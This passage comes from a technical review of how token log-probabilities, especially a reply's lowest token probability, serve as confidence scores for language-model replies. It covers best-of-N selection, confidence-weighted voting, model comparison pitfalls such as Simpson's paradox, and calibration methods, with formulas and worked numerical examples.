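Each data point was also a whole model, not a reply. The result shows that models that predict people better also tend to converse better, but not that any one model's more confident replies are its better ones. Similarly, longer life expectancy in richer countries wouldn't show that people live longer in the years when they earn more.

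A model that behaved like GenericBot would have very low perplexity on its own replies, because it would be nearly certain of them. But it would give almost no probability to anything a person might say other than "I don't know" or "ok", so its perplexity on human conversation would be enormous. Only its perplexity on human conversation would correctly predict GenericBot's poor ratings.

The paper also compares two ways of generating Meena's replies to "Why do you like the ocean?" Beam search looks for the most probable reply. Its top result was "Why don't you like the ocean?", and most of the others were variations on not liking the ocean but loving it. Random sampling produced replies about snorkelling, the smell of the sea and growing up in a desert. All ten beam search replies had higher confidence scores than all ten random ones.

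The order of these scores is more reliable than their size. The paper describes them as average log-probabilities per token, and the ten random replies range from −13 to −18. But a model that gave each of the 8,000 tokens in Meena's vocabulary equal probability would average about −9, so the researchers probably adjusted for length in some other way.

Meena normally drew 20 random replies and used the most probable one, which improved its rating by about 10 percentage points over drawing a single reply. Choosing from 400 replies made its answers less sensible than choosing from 20. These results fit a pattern in which quality rises with probability and then falls, although Meena ranked replies by the probability of the whole reply, not the probability of its least likely token.

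Token probabilities can follow ratings of conversation more closely when they are used to estimate how the listener will react. *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues, 2022) used a second model to calculate the probability that the next message in a conversation would be a complaint, such as "You're really confusing." Conversations scored higher when complaints were less likely.

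De Bruyn and colleagues tested the method on conversations that Adiwardana and colleagues had collected, some with chatbots and some between people. With five complaints, the method's scores had a Spearman correlation with ratings of 0.51 for single replies and 0.69 for whole conversations. The best of 12 earlier methods reached 0.32 and 0.55. The comparison favors the new method, because De Bruyn and colleagues chose the five complaints using the same conversations. Even so, the correlation for single replies is several times larger than any that Venkatraman and colleagues found for average surprisal. A reply like "That's great! I'm so happy for you both" has low surprisal because it is easy to predict, but the new method would mark it down because a bored response to it is also easy to predict.

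### The opening words of an argument

The likelihood studies used total or average probabilities, which can't show whether particular tokens matter more. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways of summarising a reply's log-probabilities, including the minimum. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini argued about school essays, first as an Advocate describing an essay's strengths and then as a Skeptic replying with the essay's weaknesses.

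A newer model, GPT-5-mini, rated each argument from 1 to 3 on reasoning, use of evidence and how well it followed instructions. No people rated the arguments, so the study shows at most that log-probabilities track another model's ratings. Those ratings also varied little, with GPT-5-mini giving the top mark for reasoning in 79% of cases, for evidence in 93% and for instructions in 77%.

The researchers calculated the minimum, maximum, mean, median, range and several other statistics, both for whole replies and for parts of them. They listed the three best statistics for each role and mark. The highest Spearman correlation was 0.39, between the median log-probability of the Advocate's whole reply and its mark for instructions. The lowest-token score of the whole reply didn't appear in any of the lists. The 0.39 is probably a little too high, since it is the best of many attempts.

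The paper's main finding is that the first few tokens are the most informative. This was true of the Skeptic on both sets of essays and of the Advocate on one. On the other set, statistics for the whole reply or its second half were the most informative for all the Advocate's ordinary marks.

For the lowest-token score, the direction of the correlations matters more than their size. The range of the first three log-probabilities (the highest minus the lowest) ranked first most often. Arguments with a wider range tended to get better marks, with correlations of up to 0.37. Since no log-probability can be above 0, a range of 4 means that at least one of the three tokens has a log-probability of −4 or lower. Good arguments therefore seem to have been more likely to begin with a surprising word.

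Serious faults, such as invented evidence, followed the same pattern. On one set of essays, the Skeptic's faulty replies tended to have a higher minimum token probability over their first three tokens, whereas a measure of quality should give faulty replies lower scores. The AUROC for detecting the faults was 0.64. On the same essays, the Advocate's faulty replies tended to have a higher maximum token probability over their first three tokens, with an AUROC of 0.85.

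Keramati and colleagues suggest that invented evidence introduces unlikely tokens, but the signs of their correlations link faults to openings made of likely tokens. Perhaps an argument with a stock opening tends to be one that would fit any essay, though this is only a guess. The result comes from one model doing one unusual task.

A model's role can also change its token probabilities. In *The Confident Liar* (2026), another study of debating models, one model constructed arguments and another checked them. Between about the 100th and the 400th token, the constructor's average token probability was about 0.05 higher than the checker's. A chatbot's average minimum score might therefore fall from one week to the next only because it is criticising more.

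After about 550 tokens, the average probability in both roles swung sharply. If single replies do the same, the least likely token in a long argument may often be near its end. But fewer replies are probably that long, and an average over fewer replies would swing more even if each reply were steady.

### Conversations with several turns

Each reply in a conversation depends on everything said before it, so a score that works for the first reply may not work for the sixth. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with guessing games and quiz questions. In one game, the model had to name a city and got another hint every turn, such as the city's continent or climate. Ideally, confidence would rise as the hints accumulated and match the share of guesses that were right.

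The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They didn't test the lowest-token score, but two of their measures use token probabilities. The first, P(True), is the probability that the model calls its own answer true. The second, P(Sufficient), is the probability that the model says the hints so far are enough to show that its answer is the only correct one.

P(True) was overconfident. In the city game, the largest Llama model guessed right 19% of the time, and P(True) was about 80 percentage points too high on average. P(Sufficient) was off by no more than about 5 points. P(Sufficient) had a smaller advantage elsewhere, and in a game of twenty questions with the largest Qwen model, it was off by 46 points, slightly worse than P(True).

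Zhang and colleagues then checked whether confidence rose because of the hints or merely because the conversation was longer. They replaced a real hint in the city game with an exchange that gave no information about the city, such as a question about whether this was a valid hint, answered with yes. P(True) still rose by 12 points for the smaller Llama model and 15 points for the larger Qwen model.

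P(Sufficient) usually fell after a useless exchange, as it should if the model can detect that the exchange added nothing. For the larger Llama model, it fell from 14% to 3%. But for the larger Qwen model, it fell from 65% to 52% after a real hint, almost exactly as much as after a useless one.

The layout of the conversation also affected P(Sufficient). When the researchers put all the hints into a single summary, the smaller Qwen model's P(Sufficient) in the game Twenty Questions dropped from 63% to 13%, though accuracy hardly changed. The lowest-token score is probably sensitive to layout too, so a developer who sets a cutoff using first replies should recheck it on later ones.

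These games have a single right answer at the end. The researchers say it is still unknown how confidence behaves in open-ended, creative and collaborative conversations.

A program can check small parts of some conversations, even if the replies as a whole have no right answer. For instance, a booking system must record what the customer wants, a task known as dialogue state tracking. *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking* (Sun, Dey and colleagues, 2024) gives each entry in this record its own confidence score. One of the paper's scores multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the entry's label and value. If the token probabilities multiply to 0.95 for the label "departure" and 0.50 for the value "Norwich", the entry scores 0.48. The system can then ask the customer to confirm only the departure station.

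Sun and colleagues got the most reliable results from open models by combining token probabilities with the confidence the models stated in words. They didn't test the lowest token probability, but it would suit this task better than it would suit most conversation, because one wrong station name spoils a booking.

Agents, which talk to a customer, look things up and make changes over many turns, are a more demanding version of the same case. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested whether confidence scores could predict which tasks an agent would complete, using five models and four sets of tasks, including customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They scored only the tokens of the agent's message or action in each turn, then combined the scores across turns in several ways.

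How turns are combined could matter more than the score itself. On the telecoms tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, the probability of the agent's first message or action had an AUROC of 0.23, so it was usually higher in failed tasks than in successful ones. Averaging the same probability over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73. But across all 20 combinations of model and task set, the first turn averaged 0.53 and the mean over turns 0.51, both close to guessing.

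Some token-based scores did better on particular tasks. On BFCL, a set of tasks that use software tools, entropy-based scores reached 0.65 to 0.71 for three of the models. One of these scores used the least confident turn, much as the lowest-token score uses the least confident token. Many of the figures are uncertain by about 0.10 either way, so small differences between methods mean little.

A task counted as a success if the agent passed automatic checks, such as whether it had taken the required actions. These checks measure something closer to correctness than to what people value in a conversation. A customer may get the right refund from an agent that was tedious to deal with, and none of these scores was tested to see whether it reflects how tedious the agent was.

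## Can the score choose between replies or compare models?

A developer could use the lowest-token score to pick the best of several replies to one prompt, to find the weakest replies among answers to many prompts, or to compare two models by their average minimum scores. Success at one of these jobs doesn't guarantee success at the others. A rough formula for the score of a reply from model g to prompt x shows why:

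$$m = a_g + b_x + cq + e$$

Here a_g is the model's usual level, b_x is the level the prompt tends to produce, q is the quality of the reply, and c is how much the score rises with quality. The last term, e, covers everything else, such as chance and the reply's length.

If one model writes several replies to one prompt, a_g and b_x are the same for all of them, so only quality and e affect the order. With different prompts, b_x varies too. An answer to a request to name any president will usually score lower than an answer to a question about the capital of France, even if both are right. If two models answer the same prompts, the prompts' effects cancel in the averages, but the difference between the models' usual levels remains.

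Most of the AUROCs for short answers came from one answer per question, so they compare replies to different prompts. This kind of AUROC can be high even if the score is useless for choosing between replies to the same question. For example, a model might give five right replies to an easy question, all scoring about −0.1, and five wrong replies to a hard question, all scoring about −3. The AUROC over the ten replies is 1, but choosing among the replies to either question wouldn't improve the answer.

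A score can also pick the right reply to every question without having a perfect AUROC. If the right reply scores −2.0 and the wrong one −2.5 on one question, and they score −0.2 and −0.6 on another, taking the higher score finds the right reply to both questions. But the AUROC over all four replies is only 0.75, because the first question's right reply scores lower than the second question's wrong one.

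### Picking one reply from several

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N replies to the same prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The most direct evidence for using the minimum token probability as that score comes from the study of confidence-guided refinement, where it worked better than two other probability scores for choosing between attempts at a question. The larger studies use measures with similar names that don't depend on which token the model wrote.

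One of these is self-certainty, which *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* proposes. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal for every token in the vocabulary:

$$S(y) = -\frac{1}{nV} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{V} \log (V p_{t,j})$$

V is the size of the vocabulary and p_{t,j} is the probability of token j at position t. Self-certainty is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and rises as the probabilities become more uneven.

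Results for self-certainty don't carry over to the lowest-token score, because self-certainty at a given position doesn't depend on which token the program draws. For example, if a vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, self-certainty is 2.08 for every possible draw. But if the program draws one of the unlikely tokens, the token log-probability is −4.61, which could easily become the lowest in the reply.

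The researchers tested self-certainty with Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Way of choosing the answer | 8 replies | 64 replies |
|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Reply with the highest self-certainty | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| Majority vote | 58.6 | 63.4 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 58.9 | 64.1 |
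| Answer with the highest average self-certainty | 46.9 | 32.9 |

Choosing the reply with the highest confidence worked better than taking the first reply, but choosing the most common answer worked better still. Combining the two methods added less than one percentage point.

The method in the last row groups replies by their final answer and picks the group with the highest average self-certainty. An answer that appears only once can win if its single reply happens to score very high. This is more likely with 64 replies than with 8, which is probably why the method got worse with more replies.

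The weighted vote avoids this problem by using ranks. It sorts the N replies by self-certainty and gives the reply at rank r a vote of

$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

When p is 0, every reply has one vote, and when p is very large, the top reply alone determines the result. Suppose five replies are ranked from most to least confident, and the first two give the answer "15" while the other three give "12". With p at 1, "15" wins 9 votes to 6. With p at 0.3, "12" wins 3.6 to 3.1. The best p varied with the number of replies, and the researchers recommend searching for it, which requires problems with known answers. Across four collections of mathematics and code-reading problems, the best setting averaged 56.5%, compared with 56.2% for a plain majority vote.

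Picking replies by perplexity worked less well. On another set of mathematics problems, the results stopped improving once there were 16 replies to choose from. On MATH, perplexity favoured replies with no answer, often because the model had repeated itself or stopped early. The lowest-token score may share this weakness, and it also tends to favour the shortest of the 64 replies.

Voting is impossible when every reply is different, as with computer programs. On a set of programming problems, picking the program with the highest self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both models tested.

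Reward models, which developers train to grade replies, often rate a solution by its worst step. The researchers instead average the model's confidence over the whole reply. They argue that an average can also catch an early mistake, because confidence stays lower in the steps that follow. They illustrate this with two solutions to one quadratic equation, which is too little evidence to show whether a minimum would do worse.

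### Voting among the most confident replies

A vote can also give more weight to confident replies. *Group Decisions based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (2020), a study of human groups, describes the ideal weight as the log-odds of being right, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of being right. In its example, one person thinks a suspect is not guilty and has a 76% chance of being right, which gives a weight of 1.15. Two others think the suspect is guilty and each have a 51% chance of being right, which gives them weights of 0.04 each. The group's decision is therefore "not guilty", by 1.15 to 0.08.

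That calculation needs accurate probabilities and independent judgements. Token probabilities don't directly give the chance that an answer is right, and replies from one model tend to contain the same mistakes.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tried a version of this on reasoning models. What they call token confidence is an average over the k most likely tokens at a position:

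$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_{t,j}$$

A high value means the most likely token has a much higher probability than the others. With the four probabilities in the earlier example and k set to 4, the token confidence is 3.46, compared with 1.39 for four equal probabilities. Like self-certainty, token confidence doesn't depend on which token the program drew.

They then average token confidence over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, and call the result group confidence. Lowest group confidence is the value for the window with the lowest average in a reply. Bottom-10% group confidence is the average over the lowest tenth of the windows. Although lowest group confidence is a minimum, each window's value is an average over thousands of tokens, so one odd word hardly affects it.

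The researchers tested five open models on four mathematics competitions and, for three of the models, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each problem, they drew 512 replies from a pool of 4,096 and took a vote, repeating this 64 times. In some versions, they first discarded the least confident 90% of replies and weighted the remaining votes by confidence. The table gives average accuracy over the 23 combinations of model and test.

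| Replies that voted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 512, equal votes | 83.0% |
| All 512, weighted by lowest group confidence | 83.0% |
| Top 10% by lowest group confidence, 2,048-token window | 84.4% |
| Top 10% by lowest group confidence, 1,024-token window | 84.0% |
| Top 10% by lowest group confidence, 512-token window | 83.5% |
| Top 10% by bottom-10% group confidence | 84.0% |
| Top 10% by average confidence over the whole reply | 83.9% |
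| Top 10% by confidence in the last tenth of the reply | 84.6% |

Weighting alone made no difference, presumably because the weights were too similar. If 300 replies give one answer with a confidence of 16 each and 212 give another with a confidence of 17, the first still wins easily.

Discarding replies helped a little, but it helped less with narrower windows. If that trend continues down to one token, the minimum over single tokens would be a poor way to filter long reasoning. This is an extrapolation, because the study did not include a window of one token.

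The averages also hide large differences. Keeping the top 10% of replies by lowest group confidence raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on one competition from 69.6% to 79.0%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's on another from 82.6% to 77.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems where the most confident replies agree on a wrong answer. Filtering by average confidence lowered the accuracy of the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, even more on one competition, from 92.9% to 80.3%. Each problem in a 30-problem competition is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a few problems can produce changes of this size. Repeating the draw 64 times reduces the effect of chance in choosing replies, but the results still rest on the same small set of problems.

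Lowest group confidence has a clearer advantage in saving computation. The researchers let the model finish 16 replies to each problem and used them to set a threshold. They then stopped any later reply as soon as the confidence of one of its windows fell below the threshold. A minimum suits this because it can't rise again as the reply continues, whereas a low average can. They also stopped generating replies once the answers largely agreed. With the strictest threshold, three of the models generated 44% to 85% fewer tokens on the mathematics competitions. Their accuracy ranged from about 1 point lower to 8 points higher than with an ordinary majority vote.

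### When there is no vote

Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *SCATR*, tested the same kinds of confidence without a vote. For each programming or mathematics problem, a model wrote 16 replies and a program picked the one with the highest confidence. They tried the average over the whole reply, the average over its last 2,048 tokens, lowest group confidence and bottom-10% group confidence. All four did about as well as picking at random, and none was consistently the best.

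With OLMo-2-7B, at least one of the 16 programs was correct for 73% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, but the best confidence measure picked a correct one for only 32%.

Part of the explanation may be that voting works with a much weaker confidence score than choosing one program does. If each reply to a problem has a 45% chance of being right and all the wrong replies give the same answer, a majority vote among 512 replies will almost always be wrong. But if the 51 most confident replies each have a 55% chance of being right, a vote among them will be right about 75% of the time, while a single reply picked from them will be right only 55% of the time.

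Shyamal and colleagues propose training a small network to predict whether a reply is correct from the model's internal state at the end of the reply. The network raised accuracy by 0.4 to 6.1 points on code and by up to 9.1 points on mathematics, compared with the best confidence measure in each test. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it did worse than confidence for two of the three models (89.8% against 93.3% for one and 48.9% against 52.2% for the other). It also needs replies marked right or wrong and access to the model's internals, so most users of commercial models can't use it.

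### Choosing between replies from different models

When the candidate replies come from different models, each model's usual score no longer cancels out. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, studied this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tried 34 confidence measures, including the lowest token probability, on 24 combinations of models and 20 sets of questions, and picked the reply with the best score each time.

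No measure was reliably the best. Even the top measures came first, or within half a percent of first, in only about 30% of the experiments, so the lowest token probability can't have done so more often.

A combination of models could also do worse than its best member. The table gives accuracy on MMMU, a set of questions from many fields, for one pair of models.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy |
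|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash alone | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 72.3% |
| Reply with the more probable first token | 65.0% |
| Reply with the higher P(True), read where the verdict appears | 66.7% |
| Reply with the higher P(True), read from the first token of the verdict | 72.5% |

P(True)'s apparent success in the last row comes from a formatting quirk. GLM nearly always began the verdict on its own answer with a formatting marker, so "True" had almost no chance of being the first token. In one case, "True" had a probability of 0.4% as the first token but 95% at the position where GLM wrote it. Reading only the first token therefore meant almost always rejecting GLM's answer, which helped because Qwen was the better model. With a weak model in Qwen's place, the same quirk would have lowered accuracy.

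Combining models sometimes helped. On a test of reading text in images, picking the reply with the more probable first token scored 87.7%, compared with 85.7% for GLM alone and 84.0% for Qwen alone.

Choosing among three replies from one model was safer. With the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B, choosing by P(True) raised accuracy on MMMU to 70.0%, while the three separate runs scored between 67.6% and 68.4%. Smith and Ferrie recommend starting with several replies from one strong model, because even the worst choice still comes from a good model.

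### A higher average from a worse model

Comparing average minimum scores is even riskier, because a_g affects every reply in the average. In the following example, with invented numbers, two models answer the same four prompts, and readers rate each reply from 1 to 10.

| | Model A: lowest-token score | Model A: rating | Model B: lowest-token score | Model B: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −0.2 | 4 | −2.0 | 9 |
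| Prompt 2 | −0.5 | 3 | −2.3 | 8 |
| Prompt 3 | −0.8 | 2 | −2.6 | 7 |
| Prompt 4 | −1.1 | 1 | −2.9 | 6 |
| Average | −0.65 | 2.5 | −2.45 | 7.5 |

Within each model, the score and the rating have a Pearson correlation of 1, so the score ranks the four replies perfectly. But model A has a much higher average score and much worse replies than the other model, so the correlation across all eight replies is −0.71. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

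In the formula, each extra rating point adds 0.3 to the score. Model A's replies are rated five points lower than model B's on average, which should lower its average score by 1.5. But its usual level is 3.3 higher, so its average ends up 1.8 higher. Someone who saw only the two averages couldn't separate these effects.

Collecting more replies would make the averages more precise, but even with a million prompts they would still put the models in the wrong order. The same can happen when comparing two versions of one model, or one model under two system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model).

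### What moves the average without changing quality

Length is the first thing to check, since longer replies tend to have lower minimums. Suppose the minimum averages −1.5 for a chatbot's short replies and −3.5 for its long ones. If the share of short replies falls from 80% one week to 50% the next, the overall average falls from −1.9 to −2.5, although neither group's average has changed. A developer can control for length by sorting replies into length bands, comparing the averages within each band, and combining the bands in the same proportions for both weeks.

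Temperature changes the average score even when a service always reports log-probabilities at a temperature of 1, because it affects which tokens the program draws. If a reply has 20 positions where the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the chance of drawing the less likely token at least once is 88% at a temperature of 1 and 22% at 0.5. Qiao and colleagues found that the score's AUROC hardly changed with temperature, but a shift that affects all replies equally doesn't change AUROC. Both sets of replies in a comparison should therefore come from the same temperature and sampling settings. A developer can measure the effect by running one model on the same prompts at two temperatures and comparing the averages.

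Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, also affect the average. We can remove much of this problem by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each word and taking the lowest total, because splitting a name into two tokens then no longer changes its score. This method requires dividing text into words consistently. Self-certainty has a similar problem because it averages over the whole vocabulary, and vocabulary size differs between models.

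Stock phrases can move the average either way. If a model starts replacing specific remarks with "I hope this helps", the average will probably rise, because the phrase is easy to predict. If it varies its greetings, a rare greeting may contain the least likely token in an otherwise ordinary reply and lower the average. Removing phrases that appear in many replies and recalculating the minimum, without running the model again, shows how much they affect the average. Saving each reply's least likely token and its position also helps. If half of the minimums in one condition come from the first word, the average reflects how the replies begin more than what they contain.

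Refusals often use nearly the same wording, so they can have very high scores. If ordinary answers average −3.0 and refusals −0.3, increasing the refusal rate from 2% to 10% raises the overall average from −2.95 to −2.73. Whether quality has changed depends on whether the model was right to refuse. Evaluators should report the refusal rate separately and calculate the average only over prompts that both models answered.

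The format of a prompt can change quality and confidence by different amounts. Smith and Ferrie asked each question with its usual prompt and, where possible, again with an instruction to answer briefly. For one group of three models, the best model's average score across the tests fell from 75.6 to 65.7 when the replies had to be brief. Picking replies by average token confidence scored 74.5 with the usual prompts, slightly below the best model, and 66.3 with the instruction to be brief, slightly above it. So confidence did better relative to the best model when the answers were worse. Two models being compared should get the same instructions, examples and output format, and a developer should try several wordings to see how much the average varies. Models can still format their replies differently when the prompts are identical, as with GLM's marker, so the score should leave out formatting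 tokens.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of examples, can raise a model's average minimum score just by making its replies more uniform. For example, a model trained on thousands of customer-service messages with the same greeting, apology and closing line will learn to predict those parts well. Its average may rise even if it gives the wrong refund policy as often as before. Fine-tuning can also change how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

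Holding style fixed is difficult here because the training may be meant to change it. One option is to ask both versions factual questions, score only the name, date or amount in each answer, and check whether it is right. If the lowest probability among those tokens rises but accuracy does not, the model has become more confident without becoming more reliable.

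## How does it compare with calibrated confidence and other uncertainty measures?

A lowest-token score of −1.61 means that the model gave the least likely token in its reply a probability of 20%, not that the reply has a 20% chance of being right. Replies with that score might be right 80% of the time, or 30%, depending on the model and the questions. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer usually wants to know how likely it is to be right. A calibrated confidence score provides that probability, so about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right.

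There is little reason to expect the lowest token probability to match calibrated confidence, because token probabilities depend on wording. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) imagine a multiple-choice test with an extra option that is a synonym of an existing one. A model should split its probability between the two, which halves the probability of each but leaves the total for that answer unchanged. Open-ended questions have many such equivalent answers.

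### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence, c_b, with the share of its answers that are right, r_b:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|r_b - c_b|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. A score of zero is perfect. This invented example treats the lowest token probability as if it were the chance that the answer is right.

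| Average lowest token probability | Replies | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 92% | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 95% | 0.05 |

The bins are equal in size, so the ECE is the average gap, about 0.36. That is very poor calibration, but the score is still useful for ranking because the share of right answers rises from each bin to the next.

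A score can rank answers perfectly and still be very poorly calibrated. Suppose 80 right answers each have a lowest token probability of 0.21, and 20 wrong answers each have 0.16. Every right answer scores above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the average score is 0.20 and 80% of the answers are right, so the score understates accuracy by 0.60.

Confidence scores can also be well calibrated but poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala point out that a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose which day to take an umbrella. Real models show a milder version of this. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, researchers at Google DeepMind asked models how confident they were in their answers to quiz questions. Qwen2.5-7B had a lower calibration error than Gemma 3 27B (0.06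 against 0.12) but was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.71).

### Turning the score into a probability

A developer who has some replies marked right or wrong can learn what each score is worth. Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A m + B)}}$$

Here m is the lowest-token score, and the developer chooses A and B to fit the marked replies. With A at 1 and B at 3, the odds of being right are about 20 times the lowest token probability. A probability of 0.05 gives odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% chance of being right, and 0.20 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. These values match the table, so the new ECE on those replies would be close to 0.

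Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting function that never falls as the score rises, without assuming a particular curve. If four equal groups of replies, from lowest to highest score, are right 40%, 60%, 50% and 80% of the time, it merges the middle two and gives both 55%. This flexibility helps when the true relationship isn't S-shaped, but with few marked replies the function may fit chance patterns in the data.

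Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change the AUROC. Recalibration therefore can't fix a score that ranks replies badly. On RAGTruth, where the lowest-token score did worse than guessing, isotonic regression would give nearly every reply the same probability, roughly the share of replies that are right. Those probabilities would be calibrated but useless for picking out errors. Platt scaling might fit a negative A, which would reverse the ranking.

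Merging groups also creates ties, which can shift the AUROC slightly. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) used a version of isotonic regression that keeps the replies in order. They compared it with a method that gives each reply the average quality of its bin, and with two that only rescale the scores to between 0 and 1. For almost all the measures tested, the isotonic and binned methods came closer to the replies' actual quality than the two rescaling methods did. They recommend the isotonic method because binning could change the order of the replies.

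Temperature scaling can change the order of replies because it changes the token probabilities. The developer uses marked data to choose the temperature. Suppose one single-token answer has a probability of 0.6 against one alternative at 0.4, and another has 0.5 against fifty alternatives at 0.01 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the first rises to 0.69 and the second to 0.98, so the second now ranks higher.

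### When the conversion stops working

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues fitted their conversions on the same collections of tasks they tested on, so their results don't show how well the conversions work on new collections. Suppose a developer fits the curve above and then switches to harder questions, where the odds of being right are only 5 times the lowest token probability. The conversion still gives 80% for a lowest token probability of 0.20, but only 50% of those answers are right. The AUROC might not change, so a developer who checked only the ranking would miss the problem.

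Calibration can differ even more between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared two OpenAI models on questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

Earlier language models had this problem too. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested two of them, BERT and RoBERTa, on three kinds of classification task. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on data like the training data. Label smoothing, a training method that discourages models from becoming fully certain of any answer, helped on less familiar data. A developer can't apply label smoothing to a finished commercial model, so the practical remedy is to grade some replies from each new task and refit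 the conversion.

*DiCal* (2026), which proposes a way to recalibrate chatbots without changing the models, warns that better calibration may lead people to put more trust in outputs that can still be wrong. People do seem to respond to confidence scores. In a study they call preliminary, Kapoor and colleagues had 181 people take a multiple-choice exam with help from a small model. Participants relied more on the model's confident answers when the scores were informative, and generally ignored random scores. The scores helped the weakest participants more than they raised average accuracy.

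### What post-training does

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, rewards accurate probabilities. The penalty for each token is its negative log-probability. If a certain token comes next 70% of the time, the model's average penalty is lowest when it gives that token a probability of 0.7. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule.

Rewards for good answers don't have this property. Suppose one answer earns a reward 70% of the time and the only alternative earns it 30% of the time. A model trained only to maximize reward should always give the first answer, so that answer's probability would rise to 100% while its accuracy stayed at 70%. Developers usually include a term that keeps the model near its starting point, which would limit this drift but not remove it.

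GPT-4's calibration on a multiple-choice test was clearly worse after reinforcement learning (training by reward) than before. This classic evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on the model, and Kalai and Vempala reprint the report's two calibration graphs.

Later work suggests that calibration depends on the kind of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the original, one trained further on example answers, and one that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on choices between pairs of replies. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. The other two, whose training used a proper penalty, were better calibrated. Knowing that a model is a chatbot is therefore not enough to predict its calibration.

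This study measured calibration over meanings, counting different wordings of the same answer together. By this measure, models trained only to predict text were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. The study's theory, which applies to answers given without step-by-step reasoning, predicts good calibration when a model could easily learn to tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed across meanings. That is presumably much harder when the answer depends on a long calculation the model hasn't done yet.

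There is less evidence about reasoning models. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* includes one, Magistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. After reasoning through quiz questions, it rated about 92% of its answers "almost certain", the highest of ten categories. The researchers still describe it as reasonably well calibrated. But this result covers only one fairly small model's stated confidence on factual questions. It doesn't show how well a reasoning model's token probabilities match its accuracy.

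A language model may have to lose some calibration to make up fewer facts. Here, a calibrated model is one that produces pieces of information about as often as they occur in ordinary text. Kalai and Vempala prove a lower limit on how often certain models must invent arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch. Under their assumptions, the limit is close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus the model's calibration error and some small corrections. If half of these facts appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the facts of this kind that it wrote. A separate score that accurately estimates the chance of being right doesn't force a model to invent anything.

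Post-training can also make a model's probabilities less calibrated without changing how they rank answers. If it raises one answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.95 and another's from 0.9 to 0.99, the second answer still ranks higher. The probabilities may be almost as useful as before to someone who only wants to know which answers to check.

### Other measures from one answer

Mean log-probability needs the same data as the lowest-token score and costs as little, but many easy tokens can hide one bad one. Token entropy also takes account of the candidates that the model didn't write:

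$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

A developer can average the entropy of the next-token distribution over a reply or take its highest value. Entropy takes little extra computation, but it requires the probabilities of many candidate tokens at each position. It is also high when there are several good ways to continue, so, like the lowest token probability, it can make a good reply look uncertain.

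*The First Token Knows* uses entropy at a single position, the first token of the answer with real content. It takes the 100 most likely candidates there, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

If one candidate has all the probability, the score is 1. If five candidates have 0.2 each, the score is 0.65, whichever one the model writes.

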